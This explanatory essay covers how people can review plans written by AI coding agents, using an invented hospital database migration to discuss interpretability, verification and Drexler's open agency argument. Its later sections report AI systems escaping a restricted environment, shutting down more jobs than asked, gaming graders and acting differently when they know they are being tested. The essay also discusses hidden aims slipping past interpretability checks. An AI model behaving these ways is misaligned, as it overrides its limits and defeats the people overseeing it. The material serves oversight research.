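# Reviewing plans written by AI models whose workings cannot be read

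## What a reviewer of a machine-written plan has to decide

Plan review is the examination of a proposed course of action before anyone carries it out. The reviewer accepts the plan, rejects it, or sends it back for changes. Building departments have long reviewed plans drawn up by people this way. Large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, now write plans too, mostly for changing software and the machines it runs on, and someone still has to decide whether to approve them.

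A plan here means a proposed sequence of actions for reaching a stated goal from a given starting situation. The definition includes the starting situation because a plan that looks flawless can still fail early if its author was wrong about that situation.

A reviewer can ask a human author why step four comes before step five, and has a rough idea of the sort of thinking behind the reply. An AI model will answer the same question fluently, but people cannot read its internal computation well enough to say why it produced a given output.

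### Readable text, unreadable model

Engineers create a large neural network by choosing a training procedure and running it over huge amounts of text, and the procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs improve. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that people specify how the model learns but not what it learns. "You're sort of growing it," Alex Mallen of the safety group Redwood Research told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The model produces readable text because it learned from text that people wrote for each other, but nothing in that process makes its inner steps resemble the steps it writes.

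A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be very different from what it computed. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes part of the computation Anthropic's model Claude used to add 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which is sound arithmetic but not the method it had used.

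A model's rationale is the set of reasons it states for its output. A rationale is faithful if those reasons shaped the output, and the rationale about carrying was not faithful. People wanted faithful rationales well before chatbots. Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, held that autonomous agents must explain their decisions "and the reasoning that produced their choices". Language models can easily explain their decisions, but it is hard to get them to give the reasoning that produced those decisions.

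In early 2025, looking inside a model to check its plan was slow and gave an incomplete picture. Anthropic's method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and a person needed several hours to trace a prompt of a few dozen words. The outlook has since improved. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of the neuron-level units in Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, have one main job that a person can recognise, and that 2–4% remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. He offers the new estimate as a working hypothesis, but if it holds, models are only partly opaque and are becoming less so.

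Interpretability research does not yet help the reviewer much. A catalogue of what each neuron responds to falls far short of explaining why a model put a particular step in a plan. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that most detailed analyses cover small models or narrow tasks, and that much work remains before anyone can explain planning in the largest systems.

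### Where the review happens now

People most often encounter machine-written plans in the plan mode of a coding agent, which is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. Cursor's *Plan Mode* describes the usual sequence, in which the agent asks clarifying questions, searches the code for context and writes a plan, and the user reviews and edits the plan before clicking to build. Cursor recommends plan mode for work that touches many files or has several valid approaches, and suggests skipping it for quick changes.

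In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model may read files and run exploratory commands while it plans. The software blocks edits to the user's source until the user approves the plan, except in a terminal session where the user has made a bypass of all permissions available. At the approval prompt, the user can approve the plan and review each edit as it comes, or send the agent back to keep planning. The first option listed approves the plan and also starts "auto mode", in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, so a user who chooses it also agrees not to be asked again. The plan is easy to approve, because pressing Shift+Tab at the prompt is enough; elsewhere, that shortcut cycles through the modes.

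The strength of the barrier varies by product and date. When the programmer Armin Ronacher examined Claude Code's plan mode in late 2025, it consisted of a plain text file and some instructions to the model. The editing tools were still available, and he could find no other enforcement (Ronacher, 2025, *What Actually Is Claude Code’s Plan Mode?*). xAI's *Plan Mode* describes a gate that rejects every edit tool except on the plan file itself, but notes that the agent can still write to files through the command line. The gate also doesn't apply to subagents, the helper agents that the main one starts. It is therefore roughly true that these products change nothing before approval, but a reviewer whose agent can reach a live database ought to find out which changes are still possible.

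Microsoft's *What is GitHub Copilot plan mode* is written for operations teams, who keep an organisation's servers and cloud services running. It recommends planning first when a task has irreversible steps, such as changes to firewall rules or to a database's structure, or when an organisation needs a record of who approved what. The plan itself goes to the approver. To write it, the agent lists the files in its workspace, reads the relevant ones along with any standing instructions, and uses the conversation so far. It does not look up outside documentation at this stage, so its information about cloud services comes from training.

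After approval, the same document becomes the task specification for the agent that does the work. Felder, Cena and Chen interviewed ten software practitioners before building their own plan-review tool. In *WAYPOINT* (2026), they point out that a plan used this way has two readers with different needs. The agent needs every file name and command, while the engineer needs to know whether the change is a good idea and may have to search through those details to find out.

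### Description, analysis and criteria

Dividing what the engineer reads into a plan description and a plan analysis helps, though few tools do this. The description lists the actions, their order, who or what performs them, and the resources they need. The analysis is the case for the plan, which includes its assumptions, predicted effects and risks, the alternatives the author considered and dropped, and any rationale the model gives.

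Plans in real projects seem to describe the work more often than the decisions and analysis behind it. Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, searched 36,710 public software projects and found 85 saved plan files. Of these, 54 had sections on implementation steps, 46 on the files to change and 40 on testing. Only 21 had a section on design constraints and decisions, and 18 on analysis and findings. One developer contributed 67 of the 85 files, so the counts may reflect that developer's habits more than plans in general. Only 27 files were added with an explicit AI co-author credit.

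Still, product design can have the same effect. The instructions that Ronacher found in Claude Code told the model to include only its recommended approach and leave out the alternatives, so that the user could scan the plan quickly. That is a reasonable aim, but it removes the material a sceptical reviewer would look for. By contrast, JetBrains' *Plan Mode* produces a design document with the key decisions and the reasoning behind them, and the agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) writes plans with seven fixed sections, the last two on verification criteria and risks. The Oxford researcher Drexler, who would have people review plans instead of trusting the models behind them, considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection.

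An acceptance criterion is a condition, set before the decision, that a plan or its result must meet. OpenAI's *Best practices* for its coding agent Codex recommends that the user's request include a "Done when" line, for instance that the tests pass or that a bug no longer appears. A reviewer who starts without criteria will tend to use the ones in the plan's own verification section, and so judge the plan by its own standards.

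### A hospital moves its appointments

The following case is an invention, small enough to check by hand. A hospital wants to move 4 million appointment records from an old database to a new one over a weekend. It has from Friday 22:00 to Monday 06:00, which is 56 hours. An AI model writes this plan:

| Step | Duration | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop new bookings | none | Friday 22:00 |
| 2. Copy the records, at 100,000 an hour | 40 hours | Sunday 14:00 |
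| 3. Compare the record counts of the two databases | 1 hour | Sunday 15:00 |
| 4. Switch the clinics over to the new database | 1 hour | Sunday 16:00 |
| 5. Delete the old database | 1 hour | Sunday 17:00 |

The total is 43 hours, which leaves 13 to spare. The plan has three hidden flaws, but plenty of busy people would approve it because it is tidy, with a check before the switch and a margin at the end.

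The plan does not include making and testing a backup before step 5. From Sunday 17:00, the hospital has only one copy of its appointments, in a database that the clinics have used for one hour. If that copy is damaged, the hospital has nothing to restore from. It would gain very little from this risk, because the move does not require deleting the old database that weekend, or even that month.

One of the laboratory's systems still writes to the old database and will keep doing so after new bookings stop. This is recorded only in another team's document. If the laboratory system changes a record after step 2 has copied it, the new database keeps the outdated version. After step 5, the system has nowhere to write.

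Lastly, matching record counts do not prove that the records were copied correctly. If the copying software shifts every appointment by an hour, all 4 million records will be wrong, but the counts will still match. They will also match if one record is lost and another is duplicated. The laboratory's changes could go undetected too, since altering a record doesn't change the count.

### Four questions, one approval

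Accepting a plan grants permission for a bounded proposal, as Felder and colleagues put it, but does not certify that the proposal is right. The reviewer gives a single yes at the approval prompt but may be answering any of four questions, and the hospital plan fares quite differently on each.

A reviewer has to decide whether the plan is coherent, meaning that its steps fit together in the given order, with the given times and resources. This plan is coherent. Dividing 4,000,000 by 100,000 gives 40 hours, and the other steps add 3, for a total of 43 hours out of the 56 available. The copying also comes before the deleting. Anyone can check this without knowing about hospitals, but the check doesn't reveal any of the plan's three flaws.

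The reviewer also has to decide whether the plan's premises are true. A premise is a claim about the world that must be true for the plan to work. The copying speed is one premise that the plan states. With 3 hours set aside for the other steps, the copy can take at most 53 hours, so the plan overruns if the average speed drops below about 75,500 records an hour. Someone has to run a trial copy to find the real speed, because rereading the plan won't reveal it.

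Unwritten premises are harder to check. The hospital plan assumes that nothing else writes to the old database and that matching counts mean a good copy. A reviewer who knows databases can spot the problem with the second assumption without looking anything up, but checking the first takes a document that the reviewer may not know exists. One practitioner told Felder and colleagues about a plan that missed a network constraint recorded in another team's wiki, which made the proposed design impossible. Another said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". The interviewees often checked whether the agent had understood their request, but not whether its proposal would work.

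An agent that gathers its context the way Microsoft describes would learn about the laboratory only if someone had put that document in its workspace or mentioned it in conversation. Microsoft offers a useful warning sign, which is a finished plan produced from a complex and vague request without any clarifying questions. In that case the agent has filled the gaps with assumptions, and the plan deserves extra scrutiny.

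If the laboratory system did not exist and the copy ran at full speed, the plan would probably reach its stated goal. But the hospital would still be relying for all its appointments on a copy that nobody had checked beyond counting its records, and bookings would be closed from Friday night until at least Sunday afternoon. Whether that is acceptable depends on who rings on Saturday, and the hospital has to make that judgement because it can't be calculated. Acceptance criteria help here. If the hospital had required beforehand that staff be able to restore the old database within two hours at any point in the weekend, step 5 would clearly have failed.

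The reviewer must also decide whether the agent will do what the plan lists. One practitioner interviewed for *WAYPOINT* had watched an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave them out of the work. In the hospital, the copy might be running late on Sunday night, and an agent told to finish by 06:00 could save an hour by skipping the count comparison. The approved plan would still include step 3, but on Monday morning the clinics would open using a database on which nobody had run even that check.

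## Decide what the plan can show and what only the model can show

Reviewers can save a lot of effort by working out, before they start, which doubts about a plan closer reading can settle. They can check the plan's arithmetic without knowing anything about the agent, but they can't learn whether the agent would carry out a step by rereading it.

Model interpretability is how well people can understand the computation inside a model. Output interpretability is how well people can understand what a model has produced, regardless of how it was produced. In machines the two vary independently, and real systems exist in all four combinations of high and low. People can easily assume that the two rise and fall together, because a person who writes a clear document can usually explain how they came to write it.

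### Readable models and readable outputs

Anyone can check Claude's addition of 36 and 59, even though the model is opaque. Much larger outputs can be checked too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model behind both products formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it in a language strict enough for a program to check every inference. Nobody can say why the model wrote most of those lines, but checking the proof doesn't require knowing. The checking program is far simpler than the model, and it applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. A mathematician still has to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it relies on, because the program would also accept a flawless proof of the wrong statement.

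A program that people understand can also produce something they can't read. In 2016 the mathematicians Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a search program to prove that any way of colouring the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 red and blue gives the same colour to some three numbers that satisfy a² + b² = c². People can explain how such a program works. It tries colours, deduces what follows, and backs up when it hits a contradiction. But the proof filled 200 terabytes, which is too long for anyone to read.

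A plan can take much longer to read than the program that produced it. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another with the help of a third, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. A program that solves it fits in a few lines, but the resulting plan for 20 discs has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A reviewer who read one move a second, day and night, would need about 12 days to finish it.

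Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, favours planners that let people read both the plan and the reasons for it. These planners can state goals as logical expressions and choose between whole sequences of actions. Langley wants them to store the alternatives they considered and their reasons for preferring one, and to retrieve that record when asked. A hospital administrator who asked such a planner why the copy comes before the deletion would get the actual reason it chose that order. But people must first describe the relevant actions and their effects in a formal language, which is a lot of work for a hospital.

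*From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf, 2025) examines SEEDS, a neural network that takes a few conventional weather forecasts and generates many more, typically 512. Each is a map of the whole planet's weather on a future date. Neither the network nor its output is easy to check, because a map can look fine and still describe impossible weather. For instance, the temperature of a layer of air constrains how fast pressure falls across it, and the network could produce temperatures and pressures that are plausible separately but cannot occur together. There are too many such relationships for anyone to build a test for each. Forecasters can tolerate this because one bad map barely affects a forecast made from 512, and because the developers compared the resulting probabilities with past weather. The hospital has no such protection, since it will carry out a single plan and nothing will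 average out the mistakes.

A language model's workings are opaque, but the plans it writes usually start out fairly clear. They may not stay that way. The hospital's five steps are easy to follow, but the same move written out as 3,000 database commands would not be. A reviewer who finds a plan too dense can ask for a clearer version and often get it within a minute, but can't get a more readable model by asking for one.

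### How the model found the plan and why anyone should accept it

Since Hans Reichenbach in the 1930s, philosophers of science have distinguished the context of discovery, in which people come up with a claim, from the context of justification, in which they show that it deserves belief. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) uses this distinction to explain how scientists get sound results from neural networks they do not understand.

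In one of his cases, mathematicians suspected a connection between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots, so they trained a network to predict an algebraic property, the signature, from a list of geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, against 25% for chance, which made a connection very likely. They measured which inputs mattered most to the prediction, and three stood out. They used these three to form a conjecture, constructed knots that disproved it, revised it, and proved the revised version. The proof does not depend on the network, so the theorem would be true even if the network's success had been a fluke.

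In Duede's other case, a network predicted where aftershocks would follow an earthquake. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, while the best existing theory scored 0.583. Researchers compared its predictions with known physical quantities and found three previously neglected ones that accounted for nearly all of the variation in the predictions. The improved theory is justified by the physics and by how well its own predictions of aftershocks perform.

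Duede thinks opacity does matter when people treat a network's output as the finding itself or base a high-stakes decision on it. He thinks they need to see into the network to justify doing either. Without that, they have only its record on past cases, which falls short of the standard in most disciplines.

The hospital will act on the plan if it is approved, so his worry applies to it, but only to the claims that the reviewer accepts on the model's word. The reviewer can justify the 40 hours by division and the copying speed by a trial run. For those claims the model has only made a suggestion, much as the network did with the knots. The plan also assumes, without saying so, that nothing else writes to the old database. If the reviewer accepts this because the model usually gets such things right, the justification depends on the model, and its opacity matters.

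Rathkopf thinks the separation is too sharp, because people decide which outputs to pursue partly by judging how reliable the model is. The developers of AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, gave theoretical reasons to expect reliable predictions before anyone had validated it on a large scale. Reviewers do something similar at the approval prompt. None of them checks everything, and one who has seen nineteen good plans may well skim the twentieth. Rathkopf would therefore assess the whole workflow, including both the model and the checks around it. That requires knowing the conditions in which errors occur, though not tracing each error to its origin in the network. It also requires independent knowledge of the subject. He warns that where that knowledge is missing, it may be impossible to build a reliable workflow.

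He also warns that generative models often capture local patterns better than long-range ones, so their outputs can be wrong as a whole even when each part is plausible. Most steps in the hospital's plan look reasonable individually, but combining steps 3 and 5 is dangerous because it lets a weak check authorise a permanent deletion.

### Drexler's argument for leaving the planner opaque

Drexler's preference for reviewing plans over trusting models is part of a larger design, which he calls the open agency model. He opposes it to an older picture in which a single AI agent has its own goals, makes plans that may in effect be secret, and carries them out itself. His argument goes roughly like this:

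1. People supply a goal as a prompt, and models generate many different plans for reaching it. People discard most of them.
2. Other agents, human or artificial, will carry out the chosen plan, so it has to exist outside the planner in a form that they can use. It cannot remain a pattern of numbers inside a network.
3. A plan in that form is open to comparison and criticism from people and from independent models. They can turn down a plan because the explanation is poor, without having to prove that the plan is bad.
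4. The agents act in small increments, within limits of time and money, and people revise the plan as results come in.
5. All these safeguards apply to the plan and its execution, so the process that generated the plan can stay opaque.

The components that execute a plan must be able to interpret it, but in the second step Drexler says only that people may be able to as well, "with caveats". The caveat matters a great deal to a reviewer, because a database can use a file of commands that a hospital manager can barely read.

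A plan can also leave more out when the executor is itself a language model. A simple program needs exact instructions, so any plan it can execute has to spell out what to do. A capable agent can act on "compare the two databases" and work out for itself what to compare. The more the executor can fill in, the less the plan has to contain, so a usable plan may still lack details that a second opaque model supplies during execution.

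The third step assumes that good explanations tend to accompany good plans. A muddled explanation often does reflect a muddled plan, but the hospital plan would easily pass this filter. The filter also favors plans that read well, which matters if training has taught a model to win approval.

*Role Architectures*, Drexler's follow-up, asks for increments small enough that no single proposal or action carries high stakes, so that the arrangement can tolerate models that occasionally make serious mistakes. Steps 1 to 4 of the hospital plan could meet that condition, since staff can repeat a copy or switch the clinics back, but step 5, the deletion, cannot. A reviewer who accepts Drexler's reasoning should therefore object to the deletion even without noticing that the plan has no backup.

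A commenter under the original post calculated how much information people convey by choosing between plans. Even if they could read four billion proposals and pick the best one, the choice would convey only log₂(4 × 10⁹) ≈ 32 bits, or 4 bytes, about what they want, while a single proposal runs to kilobytes. Almost everything in the winning plan would still come from the model. More realistically, picking one plan out of eight conveys 3 bits, and a yes or no conveys at most 1. The commenter would put the effort into feedback on successive versions instead, because each round adds information.

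The arithmetic is correct, but it is a smaller problem for review than it might seem. The model wrote the plan in response to a request, so much of it is probably right already, and a reviewer does not have to specify a better one from scratch. "Keep the old database for a month" is one short sentence and removes the worst of the hospital's risk. The calculation does support sending a plan back with reasons rather than asking for ten more and choosing the one the reviewer likes best.

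### What the critics think is missing

Langley would not accept most of the explanations Drexler's reviewers would read. He argues that a plausible rationalisation after the fact should not count as an explanation when nobody can interpret how the agent decides. He requires genuine insight into why the agent acted, which he thinks rules out opaque policies learned from large training sets.

He is right about explanations of the agent, but a reviewer can also treat a rationale as an argument for the plan. Claude's account of carrying the one is unfaithful, but it still correctly shows that 36 + 59 = 95. The knot theorem's proof is also valid, even though it came after the discovery. So a reviewer can check each step of a rationale without treating it as evidence about the model.

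Langley's example shows where the testimony would matter. A man drives a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital, running red lights and once driving on the pavement. He later explains that saving his friend's life took priority over the traffic laws. This is a good argument for what he did even if it wasn't his real reason, but anyone deciding whether to ride with him next week would want it to be the real one.

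Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that dividing work among separate AI services, as Drexler had proposed, removes the danger. He makes his case in an imagined dialogue with Drexler, whose views he admits he might be getting wrong. He argues that narrow services will lack what is central to intelligence and be irrelevant, while any service capable enough to matter will contain the whole alignment problem, the problem of getting a powerful system to pursue the aims people intend.

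Drexler notes that open agency is a division of roles and that an arbitrarily capable model could fill any of them, but he denies that a capable planner must have aims of its own. In *Role Architectures*, he argues that language models first learn by predicting text, an objective that does not favour one state of the world over another. He also grants that they easily take on the part of an agent with goals, including a malicious one, and that later training on human feedback could create strong preferences. Developers have since come to rely heavily on training that rewards models for completing tasks, so the concession now looks more important than the original point.

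Whether Soares is right therefore depends partly on what training has put into a particular model, and reviewers can't learn that from the plan. If a capable planner has an aim of its own, it can write a plan that serves that aim and still reads well. The outcome then depends on whether anyone can detect this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argues that people could not check such plans, while the researcher known as davidad proposes having a program check them against formal specifications.

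Another commenter under Drexler's post thought that a written plan could never be enough, whatever the system's design. Developers would also have to examine the model's activations (the numbers passing through the network) from when it generated the plan, and look for evidence that the plan is not deceptive. That seems too strong for the hospital, where a tested backup protects the appointments whether the model proposed the deletion through carelessness or malice. The demand is much more persuasive where reviewers cannot check the important claims and nobody could undo the damage.

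### What rereading the plan cannot settle

Suppose the reviewer wants to know why step 5 is in the plan. The model may have learned from many migration guides that a migration should end with a clean-up, or it may have read something in the request as a wish to save on storage. Either would produce the same text. The reviewer can ask the model, but the answer will be another output, and it may be no more faithful than the story about carrying the one.

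Omissions are harder still, because there is no line of text to ask about. The hospital plan leaves out the laboratory system, perhaps because the model never saw the other team's document, or perhaps because it read the document and dropped the point. The reviewer can check the first possibility without looking inside the model. Drexler (2019) observes in *Reframing Superintelligence* that information absent from a system's inputs, in training and in use, will be absent from its outputs. A private hospital document is unlikely to have been in the training data. If the agent's log of the files it read doesn't list the document either, the plan almost certainly takes no account of it, and the reviewer knows what to supply. If the log does list it, the reason for the omission remains unknown.

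A good plan is also weak evidence that the next one will be good. A model that spoiled one plan in seven would still produce twenty good ones in a row about 5% of the time, since (6/7)²⁰ ≈ 0.046. Using such a run to predict the next plan also assumes that the next task resembles the earlier ones. Rathkopf makes the same point about forecasts, arguing that past success is a reason for confidence only if future conditions are like the tested ones, and that judging whether they are takes knowledge of the subject.

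### What researchers have found inside models

Researchers can sometimes establish why a model produced a particular output by examining its internal workings, at least when the output is small. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model. They built a more readable stand-in for it using 30 million "features", which are patterns of activity that often match something a person can name, such as Texas. They then traced how these features influenced one another to produce an output. Because the tracing described only the stand-in, they treated the result as a hypothesis. They tested it by suppressing or boosting the features in the original model and checking whether the output changed as predicted.

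In a simple case, the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and wrote "Austin". The trace suggested that it had gone from Dallas to Texas to Austin, while also using a more direct shortcut. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model wrote "Sacramento".

Their work on rhyme is closer to planning. The model received a line of verse ending in "grab it" and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end on "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. Steering had an effect only at the line break. They then injected either "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time.

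So the model had chosen the line's last word first and written towards it, which nobody could have told from the finished couplet. But that plan was only one word, chosen seven words ahead. Explaining why a model scheduled a deletion for Sunday afternoon would mean tracing far more text.

A reviewer also cannot assume that another model works the same way. *What's the plan?* (2026) tested 23 models by steering them towards particular answers. In all 23, steering towards a noun that begins with a consonant made "a" more likely and "an" less likely before the noun appeared, so the coming answer was already affecting the text. With rhymes, however, only some of the models responded to steering at the line break. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traced models that began the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line end made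 the models look back to the first line for the rhyme.

Model size may explain some of the disagreement. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the coming rhyme from a model's activations. The researchers trained them on 1,000 couplets, validated them on 200, and compared their accuracy at the line break with their accuracy at the first position after it. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, the probes were clearly more accurate at the line break. In the smaller ones, up to 8 billion parameters, the difference could have been zero. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

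There is some evidence about more worrying things than rhymes, mostly from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. A developer can compare its own model's activations with what the model wrote. For Claude Mythos Preview, whose card appeared in April 2026, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations into features. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, says the autoencoder worked on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

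*Section 4a*, a summary of the same card's alignment assessment, reports that features for rule violation and concealment were regularly active while the model broke rules, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes some of the behaviour behind the concern. An earlier version escaped from a restricted environment and posted about the exploit on public websites. In another case, someone asked the model to stop one evaluation job, and it shut down others as well.

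The next cards contained similar findings. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that its internal analyses indicated that the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive". Digital Applied (2026) reports from the Mythos 5 card that, in about 24% of training episodes on coding tasks with a high risk of the model gaming its grader, interpretability tools detected signs that the model was taking account of being graded. The model almost never wrote this down. The card classed 6% as actively exploitative. According to this account, the awareness led the model to hedge more and make more show of transparency, but did not change its code. If that carries over to plans, the plan analysis is more likely to be affected than the plan description, because the analysis is where a model presents its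 work.

In November 2026, Anthropic scored how often Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test affected what it did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

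The card, cheema objects, hardly estimates what the awareness changed, or in which direction, so readers cannot correct the other safety results for it. The effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs in one test environment, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned a benchmark.

### When an inspection finds nothing

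In all these cases the researchers found something. A reviewer would usually prefer an assurance that the model had no bad intention when it wrote the plan, but present methods cannot provide one.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned rhyme word in only about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the model hadn't planned the other rhymes or had planned them using features that the stand-in lacked. They got a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts were incomplete. The stand-in also leaves unexplained the model's attention layers, which move information between words. In a French example, the method missed an important interaction because it ran through attention.

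Feature labels can also mislead. People name a feature after looking at the text that activates it, so a "concealment" feature might respond to concealment as a topic as well as to the model's own concealing. If nobody has labelled a feature, its activation will not alarm anyone. Drexler suggested in 2019 that a network could learn to detect particular information inside another network, but he limited the suggestion to representations that are "not adversarially opaque", meaning that nothing has shaped them to defeat the detector. Soares supports building such tools but expects them to fail when they matter most, because a model that becomes much more capable may start using concepts that the tools were not built to read.

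The value of a clean result depends on how often the method would have caught a real problem. Let p be the probability, before the inspection, that the model has a hidden aim, and d the probability that the inspection detects such an aim if it exists. Assume for simplicity that there are no false alarms. After an inspection that finds nothing, the probability of a hidden aim is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

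If the probability that a model has a hidden aim starts at 10%, an invented figure, then a method that detects a quarter of hidden aims lowers it only to 7.7% when it finds nothing. A method that detects 90% would lower it to 1.1%. Researchers can estimate this detection rate, d, by planting aims in a model and checking whether inspectors find them. But aims that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find than planted ones, and nobody knows d for those. Anthropic allowed for this in its conclusion about Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4a*, the company found no coherent misaligned goals but still described the remaining risk as more than negligible.

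The hospital's reviewer has less evidence than Anthropic does, because customers of a commercial model do not normally get its activations. The reviewer has the plan, the agent's log if the software keeps one, and the system card. The card may help the hospital choose between models, but it describes tests on other tasks and contains nothing about why this model ended this plan with a deletion.

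## Sort the plan's claims by how they can be checked

Steps 2 and 5 of the hospital's plan are one line each. A reviewer can confirm the 40 hours in step 2 within seconds, but could spend a week finding out whether anyone will need the old database after step 5 deletes it. A reviewer who separates such claims before checking any of them can spend most of the time on the deletion instead of the arithmetic.

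Splitting a plan also makes each check easier. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a report on a team of cooperating AI agents, describes giving the checking agent one claim, the evidence for it and the requirement that applies, instead of asking it to solve the whole task again. A checker that redoes the task can make a new chain of mistakes, which leaves two unreliable answers and no good way to choose between them. Trying to refute one claim takes much less invention, and the author can see from an objection what to repair. Human reviewers can work the same way.

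### Four kinds of claim

For each step, the reviewer writes down what must be true before it starts, what it should change, and what it must leave alone. Plans often mention only the changes, so the reviewer has to supply many of the claims. The reviewer then splits any sentence that could be partly right into separate claims. For example, "The copy runs at 100,000 records an hour" contains one claim about how fast the software can copy today and another about how fast it will copy on Saturday night, when other jobs may be slowing the network.

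Claims about timing, order and budget are claims of internal consistency if someone could check them using only the plan. Premises are claims about the world as it is now, and predictions are claims about what a step will cause. Claims that something will not happen, or claims of absence, form a separate group, even if they also look like premises or predictions. They are easy to overlook because few of them contain the word "not", as in "only the clinics will use this database" and "every record will arrive intact".

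Programs called validators can do much of the checking for internal consistency. But checking isn't always quicker than doing the work. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei contrasts a finished sudoku, which anyone can check quickly, with the sum of two 900-digit numbers, which takes about as long to check as to work out.

Somebody has to look at the world to check a premise. If the plan states the premise, checking it usually takes less work than discovering it would have. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counted the tool calls that AI search agents made when finding answers and when checking proposed ones. Checking took fewer calls on most tasks, and the gap grew with difficulty. But a premise that was true when checked on Tuesday can be false by the time the work starts on Friday.

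Premises can also share a source. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that separate findings in AI safety assessments may rest on the same assumptions and so be wrong together. If the hospital's record count, copying speed and list of connected systems all came from one old document, their agreement would be weak evidence that they are correct.

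Reviewers can check a prediction by running a trial or a simulation, or by waiting for the outcome. A simulation is informative only to the extent that it resembles the conditions the plan will face. *IFPV* (2026), which tests machine-written plans for simulated combat, warns that a weak test makes fragile plans look sound. In its more adversarial simulator, plans from one language model succeeded in 4% of runs in the easy setting and 1.33% in the difficult one. Waiting for the outcome can take far longer than writing the plan. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a sentence but would take years to assess.

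The reviewer can check some predictions after the step has run, if they have written down what to look for. *As Expected?* (2026) describes an agent that states the expected effect of each action, compares it with what it then observes, and stops if they don't match. Failed actions are easier to judge because they leave everything as it was, while a successful action changes something, but not necessarily as the agent expected. For example, the hospital's copying software could report success after shifting every appointment by an hour.

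### Claims that something will not happen

One counterexample refutes a claim that something is absent, but to confirm the claim, a reviewer must rule out every case. Suppose 60 of the hospital's systems might write to the old database. At 20 minutes each, checking them all takes 20 hours. If exactly one does write to it, a reviewer who checks 45 at random has a one-in-four chance of missing that system. Someone who already knows that the laboratory writes to the old database can refute the claim in one sentence.

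The cases may also be impossible to list. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives the example of thalidomide, which chemists synthesised before biologists could check its long-term side effects. Doctors could tell by the next morning whether it had helped a patient sleep, but nobody could have listed every harm it might do, and it turned out to cause severe birth defects.

Reviewers can often make such a claim easier to check by changing the plan. A commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, points out that most websites don't let users enter raw HTML, the code that web pages consist of. Harmless HTML is easy to write but hard to recognise, so the sites accept a simpler format in which users can do less damage. Likewise, the hospital could allow only the copying program's account to write to the old database.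 The reviewer then only has to read a list of permissions. If the laboratory's system is still writing to the old database, its attempts will start to produce errors on Friday evening, while that database still exists.

Here are some of the hospital plan's claims after sorting. The plan never states the last three.

| Claim | Kind | What checking it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The steps add up to 43 hours and fit into 56 | Internal consistency | Addition |
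| The copy ends before the deletion starts | Internal consistency | Reading the table |
| The old database holds 4 million records | Premise | One query |
| The software can copy 100,000 records an hour | Premise | A trial copy |
| Clinics will be able to book in the new database after the switch | Prediction | A rehearsal with one clinic |
| No record will be lost or altered in the copy | Absence | Comparing every record |
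| Nothing else will write to the old database that weekend | Absence | Clearing every system, or withdrawing permissions |
| Nobody will need the old database after Sunday 17:00 | Absence | No check beforehand can settle it |

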